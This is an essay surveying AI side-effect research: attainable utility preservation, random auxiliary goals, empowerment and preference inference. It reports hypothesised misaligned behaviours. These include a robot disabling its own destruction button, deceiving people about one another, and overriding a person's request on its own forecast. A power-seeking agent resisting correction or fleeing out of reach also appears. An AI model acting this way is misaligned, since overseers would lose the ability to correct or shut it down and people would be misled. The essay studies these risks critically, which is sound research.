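In the 2025 paper's only learning experiment, a robot shared a small grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The experiment did not test how the robot would balance several people's interests.

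The methods make different choices about whom to consider and how.

| Method | Whose goals count | How it combines gains and losses | What it assumes people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues | Anyone whose possible values the designers supply | Weighted average, worst case or losses only | Follow fixed policies |
| Du and colleagues | One user | Adds the user's empowerment to the agent's reward | Act at random when the agent estimates empowerment |
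| Yang and colleagues, joint objective | The user and one bystander | Equal sum | Act at random when the agent estimates empowerment |
| Heitzig and Potham | Everyone in the model, with all possible goals counted equally | Gives most weight to those with least power | Act from habit and imperfect reasoning |

### Do people want more options?

Maximising a person's options can prevent them from reaching their goal. In the Lunar Lander study, when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing. A lander has more options in the air than on the ground, but the purpose of the game was to land. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, so that the agent could keep options open while it is unsure of the player's goal and help with the goal once it is clear.

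People can also have too many options to choose well. Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for this, because a person who makes more mistakes when faced with many options has a lower chance of achieving each goal. It doesn't account for people who want fewer options for their own reasons, such as someone who asks a friend to hide their cigarettes. A robot using this measure might refuse to hand over the cigarettes if it expected them to reduce the person's later power, but it would then be acting on its own forecast rather than the person's request.

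Help can also leave people less able to do things by themselves. An assistant that answers every homework question lets a student finish more work today but may leave them less capable without it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests for this by scoring assistants highly when they guide a student without giving away the answer. Heitzig and Potham suggest making their robot plan for a small chance that it will start acting at random, which would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it.

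A harder problem is that an agent may widen some people's choices by controlling others. In an example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, one person is very upset when anyone walks through their garden. An agent that gives this person a weight of 10 builds a fence, which forces someone else to take a longer route. If the objective includes everyone, the agent takes the longer route into account, but it may still build the fence.

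Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate and so achieve more of their goals. They suggest penalising any difference between what people expect of each other and what the robot expects of them. They also prove, in a simple model, that the robot will usually let people pause it but will disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. They are unsure whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power as they measure it. But people may want to destroy the robot because it has misjudged how much it helps them, in which case its own estimate doesn't justify letting it disable the button.

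Heitzig and Potham have not yet studied people's power over one another. A robot that gives someone money or information may also give them influence over their neighbours. The formula would count the neighbours' losses if the robot's model predicted them, so how well it protects the neighbours depends on how well the robot predicts what people will do to each other with the power it gives them.

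## When do random goals stand in well for human interests?

Designers who use AUP don't know the true goal, so they protect other goals. In the thesis, Turner hopes that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals also stays able to pursue the correct one. This works only if the attainable values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues took AUP's success with five random goals in the Options gridworld as support for this conjecture. After the SafeLife study, they suspected that the correlation was strong and thought it might also explain why one network can learn to predict values for many goals. They inferred the correlation from how agents behaved and learned, and did not measure it.

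### Do attainable values move together?

How well random goals stand in for human interests depends on which states we compare. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five squares. One goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the left end, and another gives 1 for reaching the right end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the attainable value for each goal is 0.9 to the power of the number of steps remaining. Every step towards one end is a step away from the other, so the correlation between the two values across the five squares is −0.99. If we add a pit that the robot can never leave, where both values are 0, the correlation across all six states is +0.77.

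The conjecture is therefore plausible for permanent losses of ability but wrong for many everyday moves. These errors are not a serious problem for AUP, because an easily reversed move can change attainable value only slightly.

Resemblance to the true goal can't explain why five random goals were enough in Options. A random goal might protect the true goal if the two were similar enough. If two goals' rewards differ by at most ε in every state, their attainable values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), so an action that lowers one attainable value by d can lower the other by at most d + 2ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the extra term is 2, when attainable value is at most 10. But a goal that gives each of 20 states a random reward between 0 and 1 has at most a one in 95 trillion chance of being that close to the true goal.

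### How many random goals are enough?

Suppose an agent can reach many outcomes equally easily, and each goal gives every outcome an independent random reward. An action permanently removes a fraction f of the outcomes. A goal loses attainable value only if its best outcome is among those removed. Every outcome is equally likely to be the best, so this happens with probability f. The chance that all of k independent goals are unaffected is (1 − f)ᵏ, and the chance that at least one loses value is

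$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

The table applies this to an agent with 100 outcomes and also shows the average loss per goal for two kinds of random goal. A dense goal gives every outcome a reward between 0 and 1. A single-outcome goal gives one outcome a reward of 1 and the rest 0.

| Outcomes removed | Chance that at least one of 5 goals loses value | Same, with 30 goals | Average loss, dense goals | Average loss, single-outcome goals |
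|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 26% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 41% | 96% | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 97% | over 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Designers need about 3/f random goals for a 95% chance of detecting a loss, where f is the fraction of outcomes the action removes. Five goals are enough if the action removes half of the outcomes, as it may have done in Options. Detecting a loss of 1% takes about 300 goals, and detecting a loss of one outcome in a million takes about three million.

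The loss must also be large enough, because AUP's penalty depends on its size. With dense goals, even losing half of the outcomes produces an average loss of only 0.01, which may be too little to outweigh a modest reward for the task.

Random goals thus detect broad losses well but often miss narrow ones, and human interests are often narrow. Someone may care more about the only copy of a manuscript than about everything else on a computer, but if each random goal is equally likely to involve any of 10,000 files, 30 goals have a 0.3% chance of detecting the manuscript's loss.

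### Protecting the parts but not the combination

Even if designers choose an auxiliary goal for everything people care about, the penalty can miss a serious loss. Suppose a tenant wants a room that is both quiet and warm, and the agent has one auxiliary goal for quiet and one for warmth.

| Outcome | Reward for quiet | Reward for warmth | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: quiet, cold room | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
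| B: noisy, warm room | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C: quiet, warm room | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent makes C impossible, it can still get full reward for quiet by choosing A and full reward for warmth by choosing B. Both auxiliary values stay at 1, so AUP applies no penalty. But the tenant's actual goal is the average of the two, and the highest reward the agent can get for that goal has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

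This happens because attainable value is a maximum. The attainable value of an average of goals can't exceed the average of their attainable values, but it can be much lower, since the best outcome for one goal may be useless for another. Preserving the attainable value of each goal therefore doesn't guarantee that the attainable value of their average is preserved.

Random mixtures of features help. The value of a goal that puts weight w on quiet and 1 − w on warmth falls from 1 to the larger of w and 1 − w. If w is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the average loss is 0.25, and almost every mixture shows some loss. With dozens of features, however, there are far more combinations than a few random goals could cover.

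### Are most human catastrophes broad?

Missing the narrow losses may be tolerable if the worst things that could happen to people are bad for nearly every goal. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020; TurnTrout is Turner's online name) distinguishes two kinds of catastrophe. An objective catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, lowers attainable value for a wide range of goals. A value-specific catastrophe does so only for particular goals, as one tied shoelace would for an agent that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe.

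TurnTrout argues that most human catastrophes are objective, because people who still have energy, resources, time and competence can usually build something they value. Much of what people care about also adds up over time and space, so a bad event in one place doesn't prevent good ones elsewhere. People also often care more about the state of the world than about its exact history. If human goals were as delicate as the shoelace goal, TurnTrout says, learning that a particular event had happened could partly ruin the whole universe for us forever.

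Martín Soto objected in a comment that this does sound realistic for extreme suffering. People regret the Holocaust, and no later achievement cancels it, even if we can still improve the future. This is a serious objection to using attainable value as the only measure of harm. Attainable value measures what an agent can still achieve, so it doesn't fall when suffering leaves everyone's later options intact, unless the agent's goal depends on past events.

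Charlie Steiner also objected that an agent might avoid objective catastrophes and still take control away from people, which would be terrible for them but not for every goal. TurnTrout replied that the distinction was a useful concept, not something for an agent to optimise.

One of TurnTrout's examples also shows why the distinction doesn't by itself justify AUP. In it, a psychological trauma leaves people unable to get what they want but doesn't affect an AI. TurnTrout counts this as a broad loss because the victims would also be worse at unrelated goals, such as making red cubes. But AUP measures the agent's abilities, and a catastrophe can be broad for people without reducing the agent's ability to pursue any of its random goals.

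### When the true goal arrives later

Averaging over possible goals would be the right approach if the agent had to prepare for a true goal that it would learn later. The delayed-goal model in Turner and colleagues' *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* describes this situation as a game between a person and an assistant.

1. Chance draws a true goal from a distribution D. The person knows the goal, and the assistant knows only D.
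2. The assistant acts while it waits. It can observe the world, but nothing it sees tells it more about the goal.
3. At a random time t, the person reveals the complete goal.
4. From then on, the assistant pursues that goal as well as possible.

A taxi driver between fares is in a similar position. The driver doesn't know where the next passenger will be, so it makes sense to wait within easy reach of many likely passengers.

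Write $\bar R(s)$ for the average reward in state s over all goals in D. Turner and colleagues prove that the assistant's expected value, scaled to a reward per step, is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i \bar R(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{Power}_D(s_t)\right]$$

The first part is the average reward the assistant earns while it waits. The second is its power when it learns the goal, calculated with D as the goal distribution. If the average reward is the same in every state, as it is when rewards are independent and identically distributed, the assistant should maximise its discounted power when it learns the goal. If power is the same in every state, it should maximise the average reward.

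When the person has the same probability p of revealing the goal at each step, Turner and colleagues can write the solution as a reward with a penalty. The penalty is the average loss of attainable value compared with a baseline, weighted by p/(1 − p). The weight is 0.11 if the assistant expects to wait about ten steps (p = 0.1) and 0.01 if it expects to wait about 100 (p = 0.01).

This weight, p/(1 − p), approaches 0 as p approaches 0, so an agent should be less cautious when correction is further off. Turner and colleagues mistakenly write that the weight becomes infinite and conclude the opposite. The correct limit agrees with their remark that an agent that will never learn the goal can't do better than maximise the average reward, since keeping options open is valuable in this model only because someone will eventually say which option they want.

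How well random goals stand in for human interests depends on how closely D, the distribution they are drawn from, matches what people are likely to want. Suppose a workshop robot could scrap an old machine to free up space worth 1, but one possible later order needs the machine and is worth 40. Scrapping is right if the chance of that order is below 1/40, or 2.5%. If the robot treats 100 possible orders as equally likely, it gives this one a 1% chance and scraps the machine. If the owner actually places that order half the time, the robot has given up an expected 20 to gain 1.

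Averaging over D is therefore the right objective if D matches what the designers believe, the rewards for different goals are on a common scale, and the designers care more about the average result than the worst one. The model also assumes that the agent can't affect when or whether it learns the goal. An agent that maximises its own power might break this assumption by resisting correction or, as Turner and colleagues add, by going so far away that people can't reach it.

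Turner and colleagues acknowledge that D is hard to specify. They see existing methods as attempts to find behaviour that is reasonably good whatever D is, but have not proved that any of these methods, including AUP, solves the game.

### How the description of the world changes the answer

Designers have to decide what counts as a state before they can draw a random goal. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test worlds, warns that measures of side effects are likely to be sensitive to the choice of state variables.

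Suppose a state records whether each of 20 objects in a room is intact or broken, which gives about a million combinations. If a vase breaks and can't be repaired, half of them become unreachable. By the detection formula, five random goals would have a 97% chance of detecting this loss. But if each goal gives every combination an independent reward between 0 and 1, the remaining half a million combinations nearly always include one almost as good as the best, so the average loss in reward is only about 0.000001.

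Now suppose each goal gives every object one random score for being intact and another for being broken, and the reward is the average of the 20 scores that match the objects' current conditions. The average penalty for breaking the vase is now about 0.008, thousands of times as large as before. Goals built from features can produce a much more useful penalty than goals that treat every state as unrelated to the rest. But a passport still counts no more than a paper cup, and combinations such as a complete set of cups get no extra value.

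A description can also record too little or too much. If it doesn't record whether a person is in pain, no random goal can depend on that, however many the designers draw. If it includes the exact position of every pebble in a garden, raking the pebbles can look like a major loss of options, much as Thorstad's Dreamland turns one harmless activity into a vast number of states.

When rewards are based on raw images, an object affects the reward roughly in proportion to how many pixels it fills and how bright they are. A random sum of pixels will usually depend more on the carpet than on a wedding ring. Learned features don't necessarily correct this, because training an autoencoder like the one in SafeLife also favors recording the carpet, which makes up more of the image it has to reconstruct. Turner and colleagues point out that effects far from the agent may not change its auxiliary values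 at all.

### Which distribution of goals?

Researchers in zero-shot reinforcement learning face a similar choice, because their agents must prepare for goals they haven't yet received. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) shows that a few well-chosen features can cover many goals. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, four features (a sine and a cosine for each direction) are enough for an agent to reach any of the 10,000 squares. This fits the idea that attainable values have a lot in common. But features based only on the agent's position cover only goals about position, so they wouldn't help an agent protect a vase.

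Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, looked for the features that give the best average performance on three kinds of random task. One kind rewards a single random state, another gives every state a reward drawn from a normal distribution, and the third scatters a few positive and negative rewards around the environment. The same features are best for all three, and they depend on how states lead to one another. This is encouraging for random goals, because an agent can learn how its environment works without knowing what anyone wants. However, the result is approximate and covers only agents that stay close to a reference policy. An agent with good average performance can also still do badly on the one goal people have.

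Without that restriction, the distribution of goals matters more. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) considers an agent that can quickly reach any state and stay there, but can use only one feature to summarise its goal. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best feature records the reward in just two states, and the agent goes to whichever is better. This remains true if neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards. But if each goal rewards a single state, the feature has to distinguish every state from the others.

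Most people clearly don't want an agent that checks two places and ignores the rest, although such an agent is optimal for that distribution. Ollivier takes this as a sign that the distribution doesn't match real tasks and suggests mixing several kinds of random goal, while noting that nobody yet knows how much this would help. Ollivier also suggests penalising variation in performance between tasks, so that an agent can't make up for terrible results on a few goals with good results on most.

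Designers of auxiliary goals could try the same mixture. Goals that reward a single outcome would penalize lost options more, while goals that give similar rewards to similar states would react less to trivial changes. But a mixture of uninformed distributions would still contain no information about which narrow losses people would mind most.

### Choosing goals that resemble the task

Designers can add some of that information without listing every possible accident. Turner and colleagues suggest training a factory robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. When the robot later gets a more ambitious job, AUP can use these earlier tasks as auxiliary goals. The robot would then have a reason not to damage vases, make a mess or interfere with the equipment. Turner and colleagues speculate that a small number of such goals would be enough even when the agent can't see the whole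 environment.

One goal of this kind can guard against many accidents. A robot that must remain able to make widgets has a reason to protect every machine, tool and cable it would need, including ones its designers forgot. If the auxiliary goal is close to the true goal, the limit of d + 2ε/(1 − γ) also becomes useful. But someone has to choose the tasks, and anything that none of them needs remains unprotected.

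### Reading preferences from the state of a room

People's surroundings also contain evidence about what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot entering a room where a person, Alice, has been living. The vases are intact, so Alice has presumably been walking around them.

Suppose half of the convenient routes across the room would break a vase, and Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she didn't care about the vase and picked her routes at random, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being intact. If she cared, it would almost certainly be intact. A robot that finds the vase intact can therefore infer that she probably cares. If the vase is in a corner that Alice never passes, it would be intact either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether she cares.

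Shah and colleagues' method works as follows.

1. It assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases.
2. For any set of weights, it calculates how Alice would probably have acted before the robot arrived. Better actions are more likely, but she can make mistakes.
3. It looks for the weights that best explain the state in which the robot found the room.
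4. It adds the inferred reward to the one the designers specified.

They compared this method with an agent that used only the specified reward, one that was penalised for any change in the features, and one that used relative reachability.

| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
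| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Harvest apples without instructions | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, as instructed | Pass | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Pass |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, without instructions | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

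The battery tests show that a general penalty can't tell which irreversible effects a person is willing to accept. Both penalties discourage using up a battery because it is irreversible. But one battery was already missing and the train was still running, which suggested that Alice wanted the train to run and was willing to use batteries for it.

The distant vase shows the opposite weakness. Both general penalties protected it, but the method broke it because Alice never had a reason to go near it. When Shah and colleagues assumed that Alice could have started anywhere, the method accounted for routes past the vase and learned to avoid it.

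The robot also has to guess how long Alice has been active. It learns little about her preferences if its guess is too short, and a guess that is too long can make it miss what she wants done, though it still learns what to avoid. Two apples in a basket suggest some interest in apples if she has been active only briefly, but very little if she has been active for a hundred steps.

Shah and colleagues describe their assumptions as unrealistic, since the robot knows exactly how the world works and the researchers chose the features by hand. The method also misses preferences that people didn't have to act on, such as wanting oxygen in the atmosphere. The inferred reward usually favours leaving the room as it is, so it can conflict with the assigned task. The robot may also do a job it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

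TurnTrout proposes applying a similar idea to attainable values. When someone sets a table, the attainable value of having dinner there rises. An agent could track which of its attainable values rise because of what people do, and treat those increases as evidence of what people want. TurnTrout expects a simple version to fail because it might pick out meaningless goals whose attainable values happened to rise.

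### Asking people

The most direct alternative to random goals is to learn goals from people's demonstrations, comparisons or ratings. Unlike random goals, this feedback can show that one manuscript matters more than 10,000 other files. But people can only give feedback about situations they think of or encounter, and learned rewards have their own errors, such as the one that led an agent to stay on top of a ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

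Designers can also treat their stated reward only as evidence about the true goal. *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes a Bayesian method that does this and makes the agent avoid risks where the stated reward is ambiguous. The method had shown promise on toy problems.

These approaches can complement random goals because their weaknesses differ. In the test with the distant vase, a general penalty protected something the inferred preferences missed. In the battery tests, the inferred preferences allowed a change the penalties discouraged. A designer could use learned goals for the narrow losses people are known to care about and random goals for broad losses nobody has thought of. To weight the two, the designer would still have to judge how much unexpected change people would accept.

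### Conditions for using random goals

Random goals are a reasonable stand-in for human interests when the following conditions hold:

- The harmful action removes a large share of the agent's options. Random goals may protect a machine with many uses, but they are unlikely to protect one irreplaceable letter.
- The description of the world includes what people care about and doesn't bury it under irrelevant detail.
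- The auxiliary goals include relevant combinations. Separate goals for quiet and warmth don't protect a room that is both.
- The agent needs the same things as people do. If a harm affects only people's abilities, or happens too far away to affect the agent, the agent's attainable values won't register it.
- The agent can estimate its attainable values accurately, and the penalty is large enough to outweigh what it would gain by causing harm.
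- The harm lies in what becomes impossible later. Pain that ends without closing off any options can leave every attainable value unchanged.
- Someone can still tell the agent what they want, and the agent doesn't prevent them. Otherwise the options it has preserved may never be used for the true goal.
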